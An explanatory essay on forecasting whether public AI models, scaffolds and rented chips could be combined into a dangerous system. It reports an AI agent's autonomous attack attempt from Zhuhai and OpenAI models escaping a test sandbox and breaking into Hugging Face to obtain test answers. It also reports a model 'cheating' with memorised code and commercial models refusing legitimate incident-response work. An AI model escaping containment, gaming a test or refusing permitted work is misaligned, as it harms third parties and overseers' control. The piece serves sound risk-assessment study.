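# Predicting whether existing AI capabilities could be combined into a dangerous system, and what a forecaster must know to do it

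## What is being predicted, and what counts as insider knowledge?

Forecasting dangerous combinations of AI means judging in advance whether existing components (trained models, published algorithms, software tools, datasets, computer chips) could be combined, without any new scientific discovery, into a system able to do serious harm. Many of these components are public or for sale, so the person who combines them need not work for an AI company. Many forecasters do not work for one either. They are outside assessors, who judge systems that their own organisations do not build. A recurring objection is that only someone who could build the system can judge it.

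A case from May 2026 shows what such a combination looks like. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, found the working files of a hacker in Zhuhai, China, on an exposed server. The hacker had connected a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, open-source software that lets a model run commands on a computer. The hacker also added FOFA, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, and sent orders through the messaging app Telegram. The attack code came from public pages on GitHub, where programmers share software. The model ran on DeepSeek's own servers, so the hacker in effect rented chips by the request. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, a summary from UT Austin's security operations centre (RSOC), describes the parts as off-the-shelf.

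Unit 42 recovered one instruction from the hacker for the session of 7 May, and no later ones. The agent downloaded attack code for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, listed 84 installations and found one running a vulnerable version, but that installation lacked a setting the attack needed. The agent then compared ten product families and switched to n8n, a program for automating workflows, with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of them, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The n8n attack needed a web form that accepts files without a login. None of the three had one, nor did the 50 or so other targets the agent scanned. The agent did not break into any systems, whereas the same hacker, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

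Unit 42 called the workflow a functional autonomous attack capability and said it failed by a narrow margin. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason to discount that description. The session logs are harder to discount, and they show that every stage ran except the break-in. It remains to ask whether the combination was dangerous, and whether anyone could have known that in April from the list of parts.

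### Models, scaffolds and chips

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions, text or code. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. A computer sets the weights during training by repeatedly adjusting them on examples to improve the outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, distinguishes pre-training, which takes most of the computation, from post-training, which refines the model for particular tasks or behaviour.

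Compute means the chips, software and data centres used to train and run a model. The usual chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which anyone with a payment card can in principle rent. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, gives a price of $2 to $12 an hour for Nvidia's H100, with a market median near $3.39. At the median price, eight H100s cost about $650 a day. Narahari writes for a company that rents out such chips. They can also be hard to get. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, and that on-demand capacity was sold out.

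A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software around it that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and work over many steps. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, divides an agent into four parts: the model; a fixed text that precedes every request and frames the task; code that reads the model's output for requests such as "open this file", carries them out and returns the result; and code that extracts the final answer. The scaffold includes all of the agent's fixed code and text, but not the model or its output. In the Zhuhai case, the scaffold was Hermes Agent.

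Some developers keep their weights private and let users reach the model only through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending requests to the company's machines. The company can then refuse a request or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them, and the developer cannot take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones on common benchmarks, depending on the ability. That lag gives a forecaster a rough idea of when an ability now behind a company's controls may be available for anyone to download.

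Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get the best performance a model is capable of. Weak elicitation, such as using a poor scaffold or leaving the model's refusals on, can make a capable model look harmless. For this reason, OpenAI switched off its models' normal refusals when it measured their hacking ability in July 2026 (The Indian Express, *OpenAI’s AI agent went ‘rogue’ and hacked another company*). That test went badly wrong, which is relevant to the consequences of forecasting errors discussed below.

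### Feasibility, timing and harm

The question "Could existing AI capabilities be combined into a dangerous system?" combines three forecasts: whether the combination could work at all (feasibility), when someone will make it work (timing), and how much damage would follow (harm).

The Zhuhai session shows that feasibility, timing and harm are separate questions. It settled much of the feasibility question, because the agent chose targets, fetched attack code and tried it without further orders that Unit 42 could find. A forecast of timing, made a few months earlier, would have depended on how many people were trying, what they stood to gain, and when usable attack code for a widespread program would appear on GitHub. The harm depended on whether strangers in China had put a login on a web form, which nobody could have learned from DeepSeek's weights.

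An older example comes from chemistry. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes how two researchers in 2021 took a drug-design program they had built from public data and software and reversed its setting so that it rewarded toxicity. Within hours, the program, running on an ordinary laptop, produced a list of over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than known warfare agents. Poisoning anyone would also have required ingredients, synthesis and distribution, none of which the program supplied. Anderljung and Hazell make the general point that misuse often combines an AI capability with other capabilities, and that a harm forecast has to cover both.

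Sometimes the evidence does not even show that a system is feasible. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes an agent that researchers at the security company Symantec caught on a decoy server in the summer of 2026. Its instructions covered about 74 tools and up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Symantec found no new technique in it, and concluded that the combination lowers the skill an attacker needs. But the decoy never ran the attacker's tools, so the researchers had a detailed, plausible design that they did not see succeed.

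The three forecasts are nested, so the probability that a given system does serious damage by 2028 cannot exceed the probability that someone has it working by then, which cannot exceed the probability that it can work at all. A forecaster who gives 30% to the damage and 20% to the working system has made a mistake. One working demonstration proves that a system is feasible, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it isn't, because a better scaffold or an easier target might have changed the result.

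Whether a system is dangerous also depends on its context. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) ties relevant capability to the task and the deployment, because a narrow ability can have large consequences if it operates through a powerful interface. A forecast is hard to score afterwards if it doesn't specify the tools and permissions the system would have.

### Four things people call insider knowledge

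When people say that a forecast takes insider knowledge, they may mean any of four kinds, and a forecaster can have one without the others.

Builder's knowledge is knowing how to make a system work, including unwritten practical skills such as how to word the instructions or what to do when an agent repeats the same failed step. An engineer who builds agents on gpt-oss-120b, the OpenAI model that *SIA* uses, has this kind of knowledge. But if asked whether OpenAI's next model could break into a hospital's network, that engineer may never have seen the new model, OpenAI's test results or the inside of a hospital network.

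Company information is what a developer knows and has not published. Unit 42 learned from OpenAI that the company had already disabled an account it links to the Zhuhai hacker when Unit 42 shared its findings. No outsider could have found that out alone. Company information also includes internal judgements of capability. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examines why the AI company Anthropic rated its model Claude Opus 4.6 unlikely to automate research jobs. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy to distinguish between levels of capability, and the rating rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. A company lawyer could read both the account file and the survey without knowing how to write a scaffold, run a test or explain how an intrusion unfolds.

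Harm-domain knowledge is expertise in the field where the damage would occur. An administrator of n8n installations could have told a forecaster how often people leave a file-upload form open to the public, without knowing how AI models work. The hacker is a mixed case, since Unit 42 describes a self-styled security researcher who also had enough builder's knowledge to write custom attack procedures for Hermes Agent. The files contain no evidence that the hacker had unpublished information from any AI company.

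Access means being able to run the system and see what it does. A student who downloads an open-weight model has a great deal of access and perhaps nothing else. A skilled tester learns rather different things from the same download. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) covers an evaluation by the security company Irregular, which tested the released version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on 13 simulated attacks. The model completed three of them at least once. In a separate exercise, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code for the model to find, and then read the transcripts. Code that the model had reproduced from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the reviewers examined, and the student would probably have counted those runs as discoveries.

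The developer of a closed model decides who can access it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access and information, and little time.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

A forecaster can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls the policymaker's version of this problem an "evidence dilemma": acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

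OpenAI's test of July 2026 produced an example of each. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), OpenAI confined two models to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment whose only link to the internet was a relay for software packages. The models escaped through an unknown flaw in the relay, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, to get the test answers. The intrusion lasted about four days. OpenAI had misjudged what its models could do with the components within reach, and the mistake harmed another company.

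Hugging Face's staff then tried to use leading commercial models to reconstruct the attack, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff instead ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines to work through more than 17,000 log entries. Such refusals are false alarms about single requests, not whole systems, but they show that false alarms hinder people with legitimate work to do, in this case during an emergency.

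A false alarm about a whole class of combinations would do more harm. Techzine's *No Mythos, no problem* reports on Hadrian, an Amsterdam security company that joined ordinary language models to a scaffold for finding software flaws. Hadrian says it found hundreds of flaws within hours in open-source applications, including about a dozen that the Dutch government uses. Its list of parts looks much like the Zhuhai hacker's, so a rule that treated every such combination as a weapon would stop Hadrian's work as well as the hacker's.

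Anderljung and Hazell put the trade-off into a formula, the product of two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses × average harm) ÷ (number of legitimate uses × average benefit)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (effect on those misuses ÷ effect on those uses)

A restriction prevents more harm than it destroys benefit if its targetedness ratio, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from misuse to the benefit of legitimate use, is above 1. OpenAI's tool for spotting machine-written text had a true positive rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%, which gives a targetedness ratio of about 2.9 if the restriction affects flagged misuse and flagged legitimate use equally. If legitimate uses are worth ten times the harm from misuse, the product is 0.29, and a restriction that relied on this tool would do more damage than it prevented. The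 forecaster estimates the harm from misuse, so an overestimate can make a bad restriction look worthwhile, and an underestimate can make a good one look wasteful.

People in the industry disagree about which error does more harm. After the Hugging Face breach in July, the chip company Nvidia argued that defenders need open models they can inspect and run themselves, and it joined other firms in urging American policymakers not to restrict such models prematurely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open access could just as well favour attackers where attack is much easier than defence, and that rigorous testing before release should settle the matter. The breach supports Nvidia's argument. Amodei's has some force because nobody can withdraw weights after release, so a missed danger in an open-weight model is permanent.

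### Who asks for these judgements

AI companies are the first to ask this question, usually about their own products. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks, which commit a company to certain precautions if its systems reach certain capabilities. Several released models that year with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. They acted without knowing whether this was feasible and accepted some of the downsides of a possible false alarm.

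Regulators ask about dangerous combinations of AI capabilities on behalf of people who never agreed to the risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not define "appropriate". Government safety institutes want measurements. Staff from several of them contributed to the research priorities in the Singapore document, which include studies of uplift (how much more a person achieves with an AI system than without it) and tests of what an open-weight model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm.

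Research publishers perhaps have the hardest version of this task. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that publication venues introduce ethics reviews and ask researchers to reflect on how others might misuse their results. An editor who does this has to judge what a stranger could build by combining a paper's method with everything else already published. The editor typically has the manuscript, a few reviewers and a deadline, and cannot unpublish the method if that judgement is wrong.

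## Why can a combination do more than its parts, and by how much?

Adding up what each part does alone won't tell an editor what a stranger could build from a manuscript and everything already published. The sum may be far too low, because a model that fails at puzzle games can solve many more of them when the software around it keeps its earlier reasoning. It may also be too high, since a team of agents sometimes does worse than one of its members working alone.

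A combination can do more than its parts through four mechanisms: complementary skills, checks that stop errors from accumulating, tools and memory that turn text into action, and division of labour among many agents.

### Complementary skills

Suppose a task needs a search and then a calculation. One model gets 95% of searches and 10% of calculations right, and another model has these rates reversed. Either model alone succeeds at the task in about 9.5% of attempts. If each does the step it is good at, the pair succeeds in about 90%, although neither model has improved.

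*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a group of agents producing a financial report. One agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a third runs code to analyse the trends. A fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. An assessor who asked each agent for a complete report might record four failures and miss that the group can produce one.

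A model may also fail to provide a step because its developer trained it to refuse. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) reported that two models together scored 43% on a harmful coding task graded by GPT-4, while neither scored above about 3% alone. A developer's finding that its own model is safe is therefore weak evidence that a system containing the model is safe. The finding can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because someone else may release the missing part.

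### Reliability over many steps

Long tasks are hard because small errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it gets all N steps right with probability p^N. At 90% per step, the chance of completing 50 steps is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows that even at 99% per step, the chance of getting every step right falls below one half at 69 steps.

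If we add a checker that catches every error and allows one retry, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each step now succeeds 99% of the time, so the 50-step task succeeds with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%. With the same model, the system is more than a hundred times as likely to finish the task.

The result depends heavily on the checker. If it catches a share c of the errors and never rejects a correct step, success per step is p + (1 − p) × c × p. For an agent with p = 90%:

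| Share of errors caught | Success per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.5% |
| Half | 94.5% | 6% |
| Nine in ten | 98.1% | 38% |
| All | 99% | 60% |

More retries help only if the checker is good, because an accepted error never triggers a retry. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the expected cost of retrying until a perfect checker accepts as n(1 + v)/(1 − e), where n is the number of steps, e the error rate per attempt and v the cost of a check relative to a model call. With 50 steps, 10% errors and checks as expensive as calls, the cost is that of about 111 calls, against 50 without checking, and the final result contains no errors. If the checker instead accepts one wrong answer in ten, about 1.1% of the accepted steps are wrong, and the 50-step task fails in roughly 42% of runs, however many retries are allowed.

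For some tasks, an agent can check its results almost perfectly. It can test whether a program compiles or a password works, for example. It is much harder for an agent to check whether a persuasive letter has persuaded its reader, so the same scaffold should add less on that task.

All these calculations assume that steps are independent, which is not true of real agents. An error at one step makes an error at the next more likely, a retry is less likely to succeed than a first attempt, and the checker's mistakes are related to the worker's.

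Agents tend to make more errors after they have already made one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures for SWE-agent, an older scaffold for repairing software, running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. If a retry in the calculation above succeeded 57% of the time instead of 90%, the 50-step task would succeed in about 11% of runs, not 60%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) connects this to models making more mistakes when they can see their own earlier ones. From a manual reading of failed runs, it estimates that something like this happened in 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks, and in 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These estimates are rough because judging whether a step was correct is partly subjective. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon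 Agents More Reliable* (2026) attributes long-task failure mainly to a single early mistake that the agent rarely notices or reverses.

Checkers and workers also fail together, since a second copy of a model may accept an error for the same reason the first copy made it. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical model, treats this as a correlation that reduces the value of checking. It hypothesizes, but does not test, that a checker starting with a fresh context would share fewer of the worker's errors than a worker reviewing itself. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) provides direct evidence from a disk-moving puzzle in which each move was chosen by a vote among several model answers. The main obstacle was a small number of steps with unusually high error rates, where the first two votes were both wrong. Discarding badly formatted answers instead of repairing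 them reduced these double errors, which helped more than the small fall in the average error rate.

Dependence can also work in the agent's favour. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave agents chains of up to 20 dependent tasks and also tested them on each task separately. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate tasks, which predicts a success rate of 0.949^20, or about 35%, on the full chain if failures were independent. Its actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap may come from grading, since a chain's score depended on its final result and a few essential earlier checks, so an agent could skip or fail an intermediate step and still pass, but the rest appears to be genuine competence.

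But a real attacker is judged in much the same way, on the final result, so the independent-step formula gives poor grounds for calling a long task infeasible. The formula would have underestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of two, and it greatly overestimated the success of SWE-agent's retries. In both cases, a forecaster also needed to know how often the agent recovers from an error, which can't be worked out from its success rate on single steps.

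### Tools, memory and permissions

A scaffold carries out a model's actions and also controls what the model remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much memory can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness (another word for a scaffold). That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

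OpenAI's engineers switched on two settings, one that kept the model's private reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarised a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in explaining away a low score, but its explanation is specific enough to check, and other testers have since run a similar comparison on a newer model.

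Tools add abilities that the model lacks or performs unreliably, such as exact arithmetic or looking up today's news. With a tool that runs code, a model can also make more tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's newer model did this when one experimental harness let it run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, then a program for combat, then one that predicted the guards' patrols, and finally a script that compared its predictions with what had happened. Nobody had supplied these programs, so an assessor who listed the model's tools at the start of the game would have missed all four.

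Permissions determine what an answer does in the world. Two agents may run on the same model and share all their code except the last step, where one drafts a bank transfer for a clerk to approve and the other sends the money. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that a person verify an agent's code, payments and messages before they affect real systems. Permissions are easier to inspect than a model's weights, and an assessor can work out part of what a set of tools allows by reading their code. But the formal list of permissions describes only what the operator intended. In OpenAI's July test, the models escaped through a permitted link.

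### Many agents dividing the work

The idea that many limited systems could together be highly capable is older than today's agents. Tomašev and colleagues summarise Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as arguing that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating modular AI services, each with a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop this into the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. They suggest it may first appear as a network of agents, none of them general, that pass each task to whichever agent has the right skill or tool. Their reasons are partly economic. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, and somebody then builds software to direct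 work among them. Agents can also exchange information much faster than people, and can be copies of one another.

The change might be gradual, or it might be sudden if somebody introduced a better orchestrator, the component that assigns the work. It might also go unrecognised, because developers would have no single system to test. One suggested sign is that a group of agents routinely solves tasks across a wide range of subjects that no member can solve alone.

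Tomašev and colleagues concede that the cost of connecting agents could delay this by keeping the network sparse. If common standards for linking agents to tools and to one another make connection almost free, the network's complexity could grow faster than the safeguards. They are describing a possibility, and experiments on much smaller teams of agents give it mixed support.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks (sets of standard tasks). They held the tools, instructions and total computation constant across 260 configurations. On financial analysis, the single agent's average success rate was 34.9%, while teams with a central coordinator reached 63.1% because their agents could investigate different sources in parallel. On PlanCraft, which involves making items in the game Minecraft,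 every kind of team did worse than the single agent, which succeeded 56.8% of the time. The best kind of team succeeded 34.6% of the time and the worst 17.0%.

The logs show why. To make a stone wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, which takes a single search, and another check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between agents used up the budget for reasoning. Adding agents also tended to lower performance when a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The strongest models in the study date from 2025, so the threshold may be different for newer models.

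Kim and colleagues also report that teams whose members never consult one another amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator. Those figures come from an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

Discussion among agents can lower their accuracy even when it uses no extra resources. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a condition for when this happens. Suppose that in each round of debate, a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability b. Debate then lowers average accuracy whenever the agents' starting accuracy is above a/(a + b). With a = 30% and b = 10%, the threshold is 75%, and a group that starts at 80% falls to 78% after one round. The formula treats the two probabilities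 as fixed, though in practice they probably depend on how many other agents agree.

Debate can only pool evidence that the agents don't already share. If they have all read the same material, debate only gives them more time to think about it. In an extreme case of divided evidence, three agents each see one coin and must say whether the number of heads is odd. All three together can be certain, but any two can only guess. Debate can still fail when evidence is divided, as in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, where the debating agents scored below random guessing among four options.

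Many published successes of agent teams compare the team with a single model that answers once, which is unfair because the team uses more compute. If five agents debate for two rounds, and answers are as long as questions, the debate uses as much compute as 20 separate answers from one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and the study also tested repeated answers. In 53 of them, the team had no advantage over the repeated answers. In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, and a simple vote over five independent answers was right 74.7% of the time.

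*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result on questions that require linking several facts. Single agents matched or beat teams when both used the same amount of reasoning. Under the paper's theory, teams should catch up when a single agent can no longer make good use of everything in its memory. Tomašev and colleagues expect a network to overcome this limit, among others.

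These results count against the idea that intelligence emerges from conversation among agents, but they are less reassuring about danger. Comparing debate with voting at equal cost helps an engineer choose a design, but a forecaster needs to know whether anyone can afford to reach a given level of performance. If most of a team's advantage comes from sampling more answers, an attacker can get most of it by paying for more samples, without knowing how to coordinate agents.

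### Measuring the gain in training compute

A gain of ten points on a mathematics test and a gain of ten points on a coding test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit. They looked at post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a model after its main training, and asked how much more training compute would have brought the same improvement. This is the compute-equivalent gain:

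compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that matches the first model's enhanced performance without the enhancement. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations scores 40% on a test without a search tool and 55% with one. If a model of the same family needs 5 × 10^24 operations to reach 55% without the tool, the tool's compute-equivalent gain on that test is 5.

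Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five types: tools, prompting (better instructions or examples), scaffolding, methods of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for further training. Most of those they could estimate were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. A few examples show how uneven the gains and costs were:

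| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine, calendar and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
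| A checker choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| InstructGPT (training on human instructions and preferences) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | About 0.31% | 1 |

The costs affect who could build a dangerous system. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, and 0.1% of that is $50,000. Far more people can spend that sum than can train a leading model. The figure leaves out staff time, which Davidson and colleagues did not estimate.

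The survey is now three years old and contains no original experiments. It uses results from other papers, often gives only a lower bound, and presents its individual estimates with little confidence. A gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a model as useful overall as five times the training compute would, because extra training tends to improve performance on everything, while a tool such as a calculator mostly helps with arithmetic. The survey also doesn't establish how gains combine. Two enhancements worth 5 each might be worth 25 together, or barely more than 5 if both fix the same weakness.

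Later studies of scaffolds tend to report percentage points instead. In 2025, for instance, Pimpale and colleagues reported scores of 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a software-repair benchmark. One probable reason for the change is that developers now train tool use and long reasoning into their models, so there are few unenhanced models left to compare against.

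### Scaffold experiments in 2026

The most direct way to measure a scaffold's contribution is to keep the model and tasks fixed and change only the scaffold. Starace (2026) did this in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, testing five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels, after publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan. ReAct, the simplest scaffold, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The second has the model write a complete plan and then carry it out. The third and most elaborate divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater who reviews progress. Each pairing of model and scaffold was given three attempts at every question, and 5,907 of the planned 6,255 runs finished.

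Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between scaffolds, scoring 56% on the harder questions with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. That 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a software fault at Anthropic's end, and it falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as wrong answers. The choice of scaffold made little difference for GPT-5.5, with gaps of 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Anthropic models, scored 22.6% on the easier questions when it had to plan first, 23 points below its best score.

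Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder questions Anthropic's stronger models depended on them more. The gap between tested and possible performance may therefore not close by itself as models improve. The experiment also gives some support to the reliability mechanism. On the harder questions, ReAct runs that hit a tool error reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for runs with a rater and 51% for runs with a written plan, even though the ReAct runs made more than twice as many tool calls. Starace does not claim to know why.

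The comparison is flawed because ReAct used a different web tool from the other scaffolds and had no text editor, so the 28 points measure the combined effect of structure and tools. Starace also left the models' extended reasoning off, though most people would turn it on for hard questions.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) instead tested whether a scaffold changes how safely a model behaves. The study ran six models without a scaffold and with three different scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion) and refusing the right requests. The choice of scaffold accounted for 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. A ReAct loop and a second agent acting as critic each lowered the average score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had defined in advance as no meaningful difference.

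The remaining scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the average by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends them to separate workers and merges the answers. It often dropped the multiple-choice options, so the workers were answering a different kind of question. Even without map-reduce, changing the format from multiple choice to free text shifted scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks, so some of the 7.3-point drop probably comes from the measurement rather than a change in the models' behaviour.

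The average also hid opposite effects. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. Such a score is too uncertain to settle whether to deploy a model.

Differences between the tasks help reconcile the results of Starace and Gringras. GAIA tasks require searching, reading files and running code, so a scaffold can help a lot. Gringras's questions can be answered in one reply, and the ReAct agents used a tool in only about a quarter of their runs. Gringras's near-zero averages are therefore little evidence of how scaffolds affect an agent carrying out a harmful task with real tools.

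The largest gap was on ARC-AGI-3. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published scores for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets any company's model carry forward notes it selects, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves OpenAI's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long records. The higher score also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best score at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

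ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies' models, and a common interface does make the comparison cleaner. For a forecast of danger, the higher score is the relevant one, since an attacker has no reason to choose the worse harness. Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement between models was still very large, but much of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

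Even the 99.9% figure covers only games with fixed rules and definite endings. ARC Prize itself points out that these games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### Does a gain on one task predict the gain on another?

A combination that helps one model will sometimes help the next, but the size of the gain may differ. OpenAI's July experiment showed that keeping the reasoning and compacting the record helped GPT-5.6 Sol, so a reader could have guessed that the same features would help the next model, Astra, on the same games. But the features roughly tripled Sol's score, and Astra's 62.7% could not triple, so a forecaster had no good way to choose between, say, 75% and 99.9%.

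A combination that helps on one task can hurt on another, and the size of the effect also varies. Compared with a single agent, a system with a coordinator had an 81% higher success rate on financial analysis but half the success rate in PlanCraft. After Starace removed the runs with the software fault, the choice of scaffold changed Opus 4.7's GAIA score by 3 points on the easier questions and 28 points on the harder ones. InstructGPT's training improved instruction following as much as using thousands of times more compute would have, but it gave no improvement on many other tests.

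Rankings seem to transfer to new cases better than absolute scores do. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict performance from features of the task and the team. On configurations not used in the fitting, it explained about 37% of the variation in scores but identified the best of the five designs in 87% of cases. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks that found a similar pattern. The order of the systems stayed stable, while their absolute scores became hard to predict.

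A ranking helps someone choose a scaffold, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a system will cross a threshold of danger, because that depends on the absolute level of performance. A better guide is a measurement on a task with the same structure as the dangerous one: whether the work divides into independent pieces, whether the agent can easily tell that a step has failed, and whether early mistakes persist. By those standards, the Zhuhai hacker had picked a favourable task. Scanning thousands of unrelated installations divides easily, and the agent could see at once when an attack had not worked, but the attack still failed for lack of a suitable target.

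## What can be worked out from public algorithms and available hardware?

If nobody has built the system yet, an outsider can't test it on a task that resembles the dangerous one, but can still look at the published algorithms, the chips and their prices. These are enough to estimate how much computation a group can afford and to compare it with how much earlier models used. The arithmetic is easy and requires no experience of training models. Its weak point is the estimate of how fast algorithms improve, which also caused the largest error in the best-known forecast of this kind.

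### What a rented cluster could train

Two groups with identical chips will get different models if one of them has better algorithms. Effective compute allows for this by multiplying physical computation by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measure efficiency by what it saves, so that one algorithm is twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the computation. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, then after t years:

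effective compute = physical operations × g^t

Take 1,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

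At the median rental price of $3.39 an hour, this costs about $7.3 million, plus salaries, data and failed attempts.

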